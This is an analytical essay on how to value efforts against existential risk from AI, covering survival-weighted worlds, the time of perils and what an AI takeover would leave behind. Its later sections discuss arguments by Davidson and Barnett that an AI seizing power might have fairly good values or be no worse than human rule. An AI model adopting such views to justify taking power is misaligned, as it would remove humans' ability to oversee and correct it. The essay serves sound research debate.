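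Critics made a good case against the lower figure. One pointed out that a 7.6% chance of living in a world with more than 35% risk is enough to make the overall risk at least 2.66%. Another suggested dropping the most extreme tenth of the answers, and when Froolow tried this, the headline figure rose to around 7%. Others objected that the model requires a series of steps to all happen, even though there may be many separate routes to catastrophe. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) similarly criticises "linear" models of AI risk, arguing that connections between layers of protection make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

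The value of effort depends less on the average than on whether the simulated worlds correspond to anything real. A commenter imagined two people who both put the risk at 50%. One thinks a coin flip in 2040 will decide the outcome. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both would give the same answer in a survey, but by the s(1 − s) rule, effort is worth 25 times as much in the first person's world if it can bias the coin. Surveys of people's risk estimates are therefore a poor guide to which worlds effort would save.

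Froolow replied that the spread matters because different worlds need different strategies. Suppose a builder tells a homeowner that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year and that other houses have a 1% chance. The homeowner should first find out who did the wiring, rather than buy precautions suited to a 10% risk, which no house has. Similarly, research that shows whether alignment is easy, hard or impossible could be valuable even if it doesn't make any system safer, because people could then choose the kind of effort that works in their world.

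Another critic noticed that effort might change which world people are in. Suppose there is a three-quarters chance that alignment is hopeless. This could be a mathematical fact that nobody can change. Or the odds could depend on who will be able to build advanced AI. There might be a three-quarters chance that anyone will, including groups with no safety staff, and a one-quarter chance that only well-funded developers will, in which case they will solve alignment easily. If the odds do depend on who can build such systems, limiting who can do so could save many worlds that alignment research cannot.

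### Planning for short and long timelines

Survival may also depend on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, since a later date leaves more time to prepare. The forum post *When you plan according to your AI timelines* considers whether people should plan for the median arrival date or for the median date among futures in which humanity survives. Its writer leans towards giving more weight to the survival median, which means planning for a later date. A commenter suggested instead weighting each year by the probability that AGI arrives then, multiplied by the difference one can make to alignment if it does.

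The two rules can give different answers. In this invented example, the weights in the last column come from the s(1 − s) rule.

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Chance of survival | Share of surviving worlds | Share of worlds an effort saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 55% | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| 15 years | 25% | 50% | 38% | 59% |
| 30 years | 20% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

The median arrival date is 5 years away overall, 30 years away among surviving worlds, and 15 years away among the worlds an effort saves. The commenter's rule is better for choosing altruistic work, because planning for the median surviving world gives too much weight to late dates, when people would probably have survived without help.

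How much someone can contribute before AGI arrives also matters. A commenter on *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions* reported an argument that most people in the field should give up on early arrival dates, such as those before 2040, because they will achieve more after years of training. Suppose a newcomer can do only a fifth as much as an experienced researcher if AGI arrives in 5 years, but just as much if it arrives later. The 5-year case then accounts for 6% of the worlds the newcomer could save, compared with 25% for the experienced researcher. But if many newcomers reason this way, fewer people will work on the early case, and each person who stays may make more difference.

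These weights matter more when people know less about the date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of years, because well-informed experts disagree widely and many are very uncertain themselves. Someone with such a spread has to choose between years in which their work would matter a great deal and years in which it would hardly matter. They would also need to allow for differences in how good the saved worlds would be. If early arrival usually means a reckless race, a world saved when AI arrives in 5 years may be worse than one saved when it arrives in 15.

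Planning for worlds in which one's work matters can turn into wishful thinking. In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued that humanity was very likely doomed, and warned against basing plans on convenient assumptions. A researcher who sees no solution may assume that alignment will turn out easier than expected and plan on that basis. Yudkowsky objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If a plan depends on four independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, it addresses less than 1% of possible worlds, even though each assumption seemed reasonable when the researcher made it.

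*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* answers that post. In card games, an *out* is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a player with only one out should play as if it were about to come. This is good advice when the player can count the cards, but researchers can't count the ways alignment might turn out to be possible, so they can easily mistake a convenient world for a likely one. They can guard against this by weighting worlds by their probability instead of assuming the convenient one, because each new assumption then lowers the weight of the plan.

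According to the same reply, Yudkowsky also recommended maximising the log-odds of humanity's survival. For a single overall chance of survival, this ranks plans the same way as maximising the chance itself, because the log-odds rise whenever the chance does. But averaging the log-odds over several states would be a mistake. In the three-state example, the same shift in log-odds would count equally in the nearly hopeless state and the balanced one, although it saves about a hundredth as many worlds in the nearly hopeless state.

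### The worlds that different efforts save

An alignment technique saves a world only if developers use it, so the kind of world it saves depends partly on how hard it is to adopt. Consider a technique that stops one in twenty catastrophes wherever developers adopt it, and take the two-state example, in which the well-run world has a 2% risk and a future worth 19%, and the badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If the technique is easy to adopt and everyone uses it, the average saved world is worth 1.9%. If it delays products for a year, perhaps 90% of developers in the well-run world would use it and only 10% in the badly run one. The average saved world would then be worth 6.8%, but the technique would be worth only half as much in total because it would save far fewer worlds. Comparing efforts therefore requires knowing how many worlds each one saves, as well as their average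 value.

Rules for developers have the most effect where companies would skip a known precaution and a government can make them take it. A law requiring safety tests before release changes little if companies would run the tests anyway or if officials can't enforce it. The worlds that such a law saves would tend to have reckless companies but a capable government. Their futures may be better than those of typical dangerous worlds, since the same government could later protect digital minds or prevent one company from taking power. But if nobody can align an advanced system even with great care, rules help only if they prevent its release.

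International agreements could avert catastrophe even if alignment is too hard to solve in the time available. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer expected the present civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because people can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. He thought people would first need to increase human intelligence. On this view, ordinary alignment research is very unlikely to change the outcome, but an agreement not to build advanced AI might.

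In a discussion of the MIRI update, a critic named Wei replied that if Yudkowsky is right, policymakers can't tell that he is right either, and suggested that Yudkowsky also use other arguments for slowing down. The same objection applies to Anthropic's plan for pessimistic scenarios, since warning governments works only if they can recognise good evidence that alignment has failed. Worlds where such a warning averts catastrophe would tend to be ones where officials can judge technical claims, which is probably a good sign for their later decisions.

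How people gain time may also affect what follows. *When you plan according to your AI timelines* guesses that in over 80% of worlds that succeed in building aligned AGI, people will have gained more than five extra years by agreeing to hold off, by aligning an AI of limited ability and using it to negotiate for more time, or by doing both. Rivals who make and keep an agreement show that they can cooperate, and they may do so again when they divide up space. Using a limited AI to gain time could instead leave whoever controls it with great power over everyone else, which would make the value of the future depend heavily on who that is.

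These efforts can also strengthen one another. Lukas Gloor, commenting on *Which World Gets Saved*, said that alignment research has most impact where alignment is neither too hard nor too easy, and that in those worlds some people would build misaligned AI without outside help. He suggested combining the research with efforts to spread a safety mindset and to build leading coalitions of careful research teams. The log-odds curve shows why efforts might do more good together than separately. In a state with log-odds of −6, a first effort that adds 3 raises the chance of survival by 4.5 percentage points, and a second of the same size raises it by another 45. Either effort would therefore seem much less valuable if assessed without the other.

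Another reader of Trammell's post used similar reasoning to favour broad measures over narrow ones. If money spent on preventing bioterrorism stops an extinction, then someone was willing and able to cause one. In such a world, it might have been better to fund defences against malicious people using any technology. The equivalent question for AI is whether a safeguard designed for one kind of system would still be the best choice in a world dangerous enough to need it.

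### Work that starts far upstream

Some efforts aim to reduce risk by making institutions wiser or people more cooperative. Trammell saw the success of such an effort as a sign that the world will go well if catastrophe is averted, but he left open how strong a sign it is. The effort may have improved the world's prospects by making institutions wiser, or its success may show only that people were already easy to persuade.

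In the two-state example, suppose an upstream effort moves one percentage point of probability from the badly run state to the well-run one. The total risk falls by 0.36 points, and the expected value of the future rises by

0.01 × (0.98 × 19% − 0.62 × 1%) = 0.18% of the best feasible future

About 38% of this gain comes from worlds that would have ended in catastrophe and now have good futures. The other 62% comes from worlds that would have survived anyway but are now better run. Directly removing a full percentage point of risk, by cutting it by the same share in both states, gains only 0.019%. The upstream effort does more than nine times as much good while lowering the risk by about a third as much.

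That calculation assumes that a world that barely becomes well run is as good as one that always was. A more cautious version would give the improved world a 10% risk and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. The gain would then be 0.084% of the best feasible future, still more than four times the gain from the direct effort. Anyone arguing that upstream work does less good would have to rely mainly on how hard it is to make a well-run world more likely.

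Upstream work is probably very hard, because every step in a long chain has to succeed. A foundation that wants wiser institutions may need to train officials, wait for them to reach senior positions, and hope that they still remember what they learned when a crisis comes. If each of four steps has a 50% chance, the effort succeeds one time in sixteen, which would more than cancel its ninefold advantage over a direct effort that was certain to succeed. Upstream work also takes time, so it may rarely prevent catastrophe if AGI arrives within five years, even if that is when wise institutions are needed most.

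The improvement may also be narrower than the word "wiser" suggests. Teaching a few senior officials to take the risk of AI takeover seriously might prevent a takeover without changing how their government treats digital minds or foreign rivals. Success would be good evidence that officials can listen to a warning about their own survival, but only weak evidence about how they will act when the benefits go to someone else.

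## Whether the danger continues after rescue

In the calculations so far, the future of a world that avoids catastrophe has a fixed value. But if people keep taking the risks that nearly led to an AI takeover, another catastrophe may soon follow, and the rescue will have gained only the time in between.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord writes that an action aimed at a near-term danger can have an expected value proportional to humanity's entire long-term potential. That holds only if the world has a good chance of surviving later dangers.

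### The same risk in every century

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines the problem with a Simple Model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence is worth v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

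v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose an effort removes all of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. Humanity is then certain to gain this century's v, and afterwards it has the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r, so the gain is

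v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v

Removing this century's risk gains one century's value, v, whatever the size of the risk. Removing a 20% risk gives a one-in-five chance of saving a future worth 5v, and removing a 0.1% risk gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a future worth 1,000v, so the expected gain is v in both cases. An effort that removes a fraction f of this century's risk gains fv.

Thomas Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018) gives an early published account of the model. It quotes Ord's explanation that either the risk is high and there is little future to come, or the risk is low and nobody can reduce it by much, with no sweet spot in between.

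If an effort instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it does less good the higher the risk is. Cutting 0.1 percentage points gains 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005v if it is 20%. Thorstad concludes that people who call the risk very high weaken the case that reducing it has astronomical value, unless they also expect the risk to fall.

The same problem arises if AI is only one danger among several. Suppose half of a 20% risk comes from AI and half from other sources. Permanently removing the AI half would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v, because the other half would remain. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, found that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had left the risk from other sources out of an estimate for biological risks. In one of their models, they had put the cost of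 saving a year of life through biosecurity at $18 to $50. Correcting for a total risk of 20% a century raised this to between $7,100 and $20,000. When Thorstad also counted only the risk prevented in this century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000.

He makes a related objection to Bostrom's calculation that reducing risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumed a future of a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. One generation can do little to keep the risk that low for the next ten million centuries.

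### When nobody knows how high the risk is

The Simple Model takes r, the risk per century, as known. Suppose instead that the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% a century, and that its true value stays constant forever.

| | Low-risk state | High-risk state | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per century | 0.1% | 20% | 10.05% |
| Value of the future if humanity survives this century | 1,000v | 5v | 502.5v |
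| Gain from removing this century's risk | v | v | v |

Multiplying the mean risk by the mean value of a future that survives this century gives 50.5v, but the true gain is v. The product is too high because the long futures are in the low-risk state, while 99.5% of the catastrophes that an effort could avert are in the high-risk state. The average surviving world is worth 557.5v, slightly more than the mean in the table, because fewer high-risk worlds survive. With that figure, the same multiplication gives 56v.

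This discount applies only because dangerous worlds have short futures. A century in the high-risk state is just as good as one in the low-risk state. Thorstad notes a similar fault in the biosecurity estimate, which multiplies separate estimates of the number of catastrophes and the number of future lives at stake, although riskier futures contain fewer expected lives.

In their SF model, MacAskill and Trammell treat the chance of surviving later centuries as a constant. They admit in footnotes to Forethought's report that this isn't strictly true, but think that relaxing the assumption would strengthen their case. A world where someone averts a catastrophe is probably more prone to catastrophes in general, so it is less likely to survive later centuries.

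In their two-state example, the average surviving world is worth 6.3 times as much as the average saved one if neither state faces any danger after this century. If both states keep their risks of 2% and 38% for another ten centuries before becoming safe, the ratio rises to about 12. It can't go much higher, because by then the one saved world in twenty that is well run provides nearly all the value.

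The danger can also return within the same century, so MacAskill and Trammell think that raising the chance of surviving the century may be harder than it looks. If the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.02% or 1%, the chance of surviving the next 70 years is 74%. Someone who then learns that they have just prevented a catastrophe should be 98% confident that the yearly risk is 1%, and should lower their estimate of the chance of surviving the next 70 years to 50%.

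### The time of perils

The main reply is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many civilisations discovering technologies that could destroy them. Some would learn to limit the use of these technologies and survive the dangerous period, while others would perish.

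If the hypothesis is true, the discount in the example disappears. Suppose that after this century the risk falls to 0.1% in both states. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v in either state, so removing the mean risk of 10.05% gains 100.5v. Simple multiplication gives the same answer because the future after survival is equally long in both states.

The risk has to fall soon and by a large amount. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his paper, Thorstad calculates the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period. If the danger never ended, the gain would be 0.1v.

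| Risk per century after the danger ends | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

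People are unlikely to be certain that the danger will end, but a moderate chance may be enough. A report on the hypothesis by the research organisation Rethink Priorities quotes Carl Shulman, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI. He thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He argues that if the chance of reaching such a state is more than 50%, civilisation's life expectancy is almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if reaching it were certain.

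For saved worlds to have high value, that chance has to be high in the dangerous worlds in particular. The next table extends the invented example. In it, the low-risk state is already safe, and the first column gives the chance that the high-risk state becomes equally safe after this century.

| Chance that the high-risk state becomes safe | True gain | Simple multiplication | Overstated by a factor of |
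|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1v | 50.5v | 50 |
| 10% | 11v | 55.5v | 5 |
| 50% | 50.8v | 75.5v | 1.5 |
| 100% | 100.5v | 100.5v | 1 |

Someone who accepts the 10% in the second row should think that a saved world has only about a 10% chance of lasting safety, but that surviving worlds as a whole have about a 60% chance, because most of them were never in much danger. If they look only at the 60%, they may feel that they agree with Shulman.

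Sittler argues that if only a few causes, such as pandemics and major wars, produce most of the risk, then a civilisation that survives for a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them, so risk should decline over time. Some of that decline would happen even if no world became safer, because dangerous worlds are less likely to survive. In the example where each world's risk never changes, nine out of ten worlds that survive ten centuries are low-risk, and the average risk among survivors has fallen from 10% to 2%, but removing this century's risk is still worth only v. The time of perils reply requires dangerous worlds to become safer, which a declining average does not establish.

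### How much the pattern of later risk matters

In *Technical Report*, a companion study from Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán compares several patterns of later risk. He works in years instead of centuries and varies how long an effort's effects last. He also lets the value of a year grow, since a civilisation that spreads through space could support more people.

One of his patterns is based on the *great filter* hypothesis, under which humanity will face one or more periods of unusually high extinction risk with safer periods in between. The time of perils is the version with a single filter. The table gives the value of cutting extinction risk by 0.01% of its level for five years, measured in units of the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023.

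| Pattern of risk | Value of a year stays constant | Grows linearly | Grows with the square of time | Grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 |

The top left figure agrees with the Simple Model, since removing 0.01% of the risk for five years gains 0.01% of five years' value. In the time of perils, the same effort is worth about 18 times as much if the value of a year stays constant, and about 160,000 times as much if it grows with the cube of time. A gradual decline in risk adds little value at the settings he used.

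Muñoz Morán writes that adding a second filter reduces the value of the effort by about 25%, though the figures in his table imply about 19%. The reduction is small because most worlds that pass the first filter also pass the second. If the effort lasts for 2,000 years, its value is about 22% higher with two filters than with one, presumably because the effort then helps with both filters. He doubts that many efforts last longer than 50 years, since politics and technology change.

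A later danger that every world faces equally would lower the value of saved and surviving worlds in the same proportion, so it would not create a selection effect either. Saved worlds lose a larger share of their value than surviving worlds only if they face more later dangers or survive them less often.

Growth makes such a difference more important. In the earlier example with a constant risk of 0.1% or 20%, suppose that the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v, and so on. Removing this century's risk would then gain 502.5v, much more than v, but simple multiplication gives about 50,000v, which is too high by a factor of 100 instead of 50. Growth mostly benefits worlds that last a long time, and few of the saved worlds do. People who expect the future to be enormous therefore have more reason to ask whether the worlds they save will stay safe.

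### Whether AI could end the danger

Many people who worry about AI think that aligned AI would also end the time of perils. It could detect dangerous pathogens, develop defences against them, and stop anyone from building a misaligned AI. It could also help people settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. And it could keep preventing catastrophes for a very long time, whereas human institutions that do this may weaken as people lose interest.

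That would help with a difficulty Thorstad raises in *Three mistakes*. Keeping risk low for millions of years requires almost every generation to make sacrifices, mainly for people not yet born, and no generation can punish a later one for being careless. A few careless generations could undo the work of thousands of earlier ones. If AI systems went on enforcing the same safeguards, those safeguards would not depend on each generation's willingness to renew them.

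In his Rethink Priorities report on the hypothesis, David Bernard divides the case into 18 premises and finds all of them controversial to some degree. Five concern what happens after people align an AI: it must be able to deal with the other existential risks, it must be able to stop misaligned AIs, it must stay aligned indefinitely, bad actors must never control it, and there must be no unknown dangers that it fails to foresee.

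Each of these could fail. Engineered diseases may be much easier to attack with than to defend against, and the only solution might then be more surveillance than people will accept. AI might speed up arms races and make a war between great powers more likely. Developers might make their systems less capable to keep them safe, and the systems might then be too weak to stop other dangers. An AI that does what its developers want could also help a terrorist or a dictator who gained control of it.

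Bernard calculates that if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the whole case would have a 0.56% chance of being true. At 50% each, the chance would be 0.00038%. He warns that such calculations can mislead, since the premises are related and some may be unnecessary.

Several of the premises concern how high the present risk is, how good future lives would be, or how to count future people, rather than whether the danger continues. Multiplying the probabilities of only the five premises about lasting safety gives 24% if each is 75% likely, and 59% if each is 90% likely. Even these figures may be too low, because an AI powerful enough to stop every misaligned AI could probably stop most bioweapons too. In the invented example, a 24% chance that dangerous worlds become safe would give a gain of about 25v, a quarter of what certainty would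 give but still far above the Simple Model's v.

Thorstad objects to the time of perils, but in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, because it raises too many questions to answer in one paper. One of his general points still applies to it. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why people will learn to manage new technologies faster than they invent them. People think risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, and future ones will probably be more powerful still. Sittler illustrates the problem with Bostrom's urn, from which humanity draws new inventions, any of which might be fatal. If 500 more inventions each carry a 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all is below 1%. Aligned AI might make each invention safer, but it would also greatly speed up the rate of invention.

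Thorstad discusses three other ways the danger might end. One is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by uniting to protect its common future. He replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as each of these countries has now. Even if the risk fell in the same proportion, from 20% to 1%, reducing it now would still not be worth very much by his figures.

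Another argument that the danger will fall comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should spend more on safety until the risk is close to zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas AI and bioweapons become dangerous through advances in technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others. This second objection is especially strong for worlds that have just come through an AI race, because their governments have shown that they will take large risks to keep up with rivals.

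Space settlement would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total of 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around other stars might have years to prepare, but he doesn't expect this protection for many millennia. AI could bring it forward by speeding up space travel, though a hostile AI could use the same ships to reach them.

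How people avert an AI takeover probably affects whether the danger continues. If they do it by learning to align very capable systems, they will have the tools that Shulman's hope depends on. If they catch one misaligned system just before it escapes, its developers may build another the next year. A ban on advanced AI could prevent takeover while it lasts, but people would then have to manage engineered diseases and other new weapons without advanced AI. Two efforts that lower this century's risk by the same amount could therefore lead to very different expectations of how long the world will survive.

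## What the catastrophe would have left instead

Averting a catastrophe gains only the difference in value between the future it saves and the one that would have followed the catastrophe, which most of the calculations so far set at zero. A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* therefore suggested also asking "which world gets precluded", and gave four examples. If the Earth exploded, no life would remain on it. If a pandemic killed every human, another intelligent species might evolve to take our place. An unaligned AI might go on to conquer the wider universe. A catastrophe short of extinction might leave people unable to do the good they could otherwise have done.

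The commenter, who was highly unsure, guessed that the disappointing human future would be the worst of the four, followed by the other species, the unaligned AI and the lifeless Earth. This order implies that the first three would be worse than nothing. Anyone who thinks a mediocre human future is worth having would rank them differently, and would also estimate a different gain from averting each catastrophe.

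### Subtracting the replaced future

Write L for the value of whatever a catastrophe leaves behind in a given state. The gain from an effort is then

gain = Σ p·d·(V − L)

In the two-state example, the average saved world is worth 1.9% of the best feasible future. If a takeover would have been worth 1%, preventing it gains 0.9 percentage points on average. All of that gain comes from the one saved world in twenty that is well run, because the badly run worlds are also worth 1%. If a takeover were worth 2%, preventing it would lose 0.1 percentage points on average.

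Subtracting the value of a takeover also changes the size of the discount. The average surviving world in the example is worth 12.0%, which is 11.0 percentage points more than a takeover worth 1%, so the ordinary calculation is too high by a factor of about 12 instead of 6.3. If a takeover were worth −10%, the calculation would be too high by less than a factor of two. People who think a takeover would be terrible therefore have less reason to worry that the worlds they save will be mediocre.

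MacAskill and Trammell write in Forethought's report that, from many perspectives, a future under misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. On their scale, a takeover worth 1% counts as a poor form of survival, but the value of averting it is still the value of the alternative future minus that 1%.

The number of people who survive a takeover is a poor guide to L. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that most people's plans should change little whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. Even if humanity survived, it would have lost control, and the long-run future would probably be much worse.

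### Takeovers by nearly aligned AI

A small improvement in alignment prevents takeovers in worlds where the AI was barely misaligned enough to take over. Those takeovers may differ in value from the average one. Suppose nine takeovers in ten would be worth 0.1% and the tenth, by a nearly aligned AI, would be worth 1%. The average takeover is then worth 0.19%, and replacing it with a future worth 1.9% gains about 1.7%. Preventing only the takeovers by nearly aligned AI gains 0.9%, about half as much. But if nearly aligned AI would cause great suffering, as some writers fear, its takeover might be worth −1%, and preventing it would gain 2.9%.

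In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that an AI could seize power and still have fairly good values. Whether it seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts human control and respects the law, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept control, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad. Developers reward today's systems for being helpful, honest and harmless, so Davidson expects an AI that took over to pursue goals people would recognise. Such an AI might waste large parts of the future but still create a great deal of value.

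But he also argues that we know much less about the values of future AI systems than about those of people, so the systems that seize power could be far worse than the average system. Developers may also come to rely mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward steady progress and efficient use of resources. An AI with such drives might fill the future with things worth almost nothing to people.

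Davidson mainly compares an AI takeover with a takeover by a person or small group using AI. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, because the people most willing to seize the world are probably more selfish than average and may be vengeful or sadistic. He calls this a rough note and is not very confident in it. The comparison matters here because a world saved from AI takeover could still be taken over by humans. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* found it "kind of embarrassing" how little thought that forum had given to whether a typical future under human control would be good. The commenter was not confident it would be, even if the United States government held the power.

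People could also try to raise L directly. MacAskill and Trammell suggest choosing an AI's goals so that the future would be good even if alignment failed and the AI disempowered humanity. In the two-state example, where the total risk is 20%, raising the value of every takeover from 0 to 1% would gain 0.2% of the best feasible future, about ten times the gain from cutting the risk by one percentage point. Davidson suggests training software-writing AIs in simulated companies, where they deal with colleagues and customers, and where developers sometimes check how honestly and kindly they behave. He thinks this could make a takeover less likely and less bad.

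### Whether unaligned AI could create anything of value

Matthew Barnett goes further in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), arguing that a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare no matter who enjoys it, has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI. A giant asteroid would leave an empty world, but an AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation of AIs, who might be conscious and get what they want. On this view, alignment matters if it makes future beings more likely to be conscious or to want to create other conscious beings, and Barnett doubts that it does either.

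Many people think that octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, Barnett reasons, it may arise easily in complex minds, including unaligned AIs. Having a strange goal would not prevent an AI from being conscious. It might enjoy making a paperclip, just as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch.

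Few people share the total utilitarian's wish to create conscious beings. When people do create other conscious beings, they usually do so to use them, as with animals raised for meat. Barnett expects that people with aligned AI would spend most of their wealth on themselves. Whether the AIs serving them were conscious would then depend on which kind of AI did the work most cheaply, and that would be much the same under unaligned AI.

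Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Barnett about where most of the value would come from. He argued that a computer built to run good lives could produce far more value than an equally powerful one that runs a factory and happens to be conscious. The important question is therefore who would deliberately use resources to create good lives, even if they were a small minority. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to converge on moral views like his much more than AIs would. Barnett answered that an AI's happiness counts as much as any other, even if the AI pursues it for selfish reasons. Greenblatt responded that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, so far fewer beings would exist to be happy.

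Rohin Shah put a similar argument into a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible moral outlooks, one of which is his own. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including his, and an AI aligned with humanity gives each a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds n outlooks picked at random from the million and gives each a weight of 1/n. The chance that Shah's outlook is among them is n/1,000,000, so its expected weight is one in a million whatever n is. By Shah's standards, the aligned AI is therefore a thousand times better.

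A random draw seems a poor model of a nearly aligned AI. If the AI holds 1,000 outlooks and half of them come from humanity's set, Shah's outlook has a one-in-two chance of being included, and its expected weight is 1/2,000. By this measure, a nearly aligned takeover is worth half as much as full alignment and 500 times as much as takeover by the random AI. The gain from averting a takeover could depend more on how close the AI's values were to humanity's than on anything about the world that was saved.

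Barnett asked whether Shah would worry in the same way about the next generation of people, whose values are also unknown. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so human values can change greatly without AI. Shah said he would worry if later generations glorified war and slavery. But he expects their values to be closer to his than an AI's would be, because he shares much more background with them.

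Greenblatt's argument seems stronger to me for anyone who thinks most of the possible value lies in futures that people deliberately make good, but it depends on which people end up in charge.

 In a badly run world, thoughtful altruists may control very few resources, and human rule would then have less advantage over rule by AI.

### Other civilisations

If humans die out and no AI replaces them, someone else may eventually use the resources they would have used. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. They think there is perhaps about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. Preventing a pandemic that would kill all humans therefore gains less than it seems to. An AI that spread through space would leave fewer resources for any successor.

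Their formula for the effect of aliens on Flourishing is

F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

Here f is the expected value of the future given survival, and f* is the value of the best feasible future, both estimated as if there were no aliens. A is the fraction of the resources we would have used that aliens would use if we were absent. The formula assumes that we and the aliens would evenly split the resources we both wanted, that we would use them equally well on average, and that value grows in proportion to resources.

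Suppose f is 10, f* is 100 and A is one half. Then fA/2 is 2.5, and F is 7.5/97.5, or 7.7%, instead of 10%. The aliens lower F because some of what we would achieve only replaces what they would have achieved.

The formula subtracts what the aliens lose by sharing with us, but it seems to leave out what we lose by sharing with them. Suppose A were 1, so that aliens just as good as us would use everything in our absence. Our existence should then make no difference, yet the numerator would still be f/2. The table counts both losses, using the same figures as before, and adds a case in which a worthless AI takes over and shares resources with the aliens as we would.

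| Outcome | Value from Earth | Value from aliens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Humanity dies out and nothing replaces it on Earth | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Worthless AI spreads from Earth | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Preventing the extinction gains 5 units and preventing the takeover gains 7.5. With both losses included, F is 5/72.5, or 6.9%.

The last row creates a problem of definition, because an AI that displaces good aliens makes the universe worse than if Earth had never produced intelligent life. That outcome's value is well below zero, so the takeover would count as survival under MacAskill and Trammell's definition. To avoid winning the argument for Flourishing by relabelling work against takeover, they propose measuring value from the level that a worthless, spreading AI would leave. They say that aliens still lower F on this measure, but by the accounting in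 the table F stays at 10%, because sharing with aliens reduces the value of the expected future and of the best one by the same proportion.

### Whether humanity's survival makes much difference

Maxime Riché has proposed a stronger claim, the *Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*. It holds that little value would be lost if humanity never spread into space, because other civilisations would use most of the same resources about as well. His best guess is that others would take 84% of the resources humanity's descendants would have used, and he assumes they would produce 90% as much value from each unit. The product is 0.756, so he treats the hypothesis as about 75% correct.

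He then compares several kinds of work. In his optimistic scenario, alignment succeeds half the time, and when it fails, misaligned AI spreads into space half the time. An aligned future in space is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. Two thirds of the futures in which Earth's civilisation spreads are aligned, so the average one is worth 0.67. If others would recover 75% of that, or 0.50, work that makes Earth's civilisation more likely to spread gains only 0.17.

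| What the effort makes more likely | Gain if nobody replaces humanity | Gain if others recover 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's civilisation spreads into space | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| The civilisation that spreads is aligned | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A misaligned AI fails to spread | 0.00 | 0.50 |

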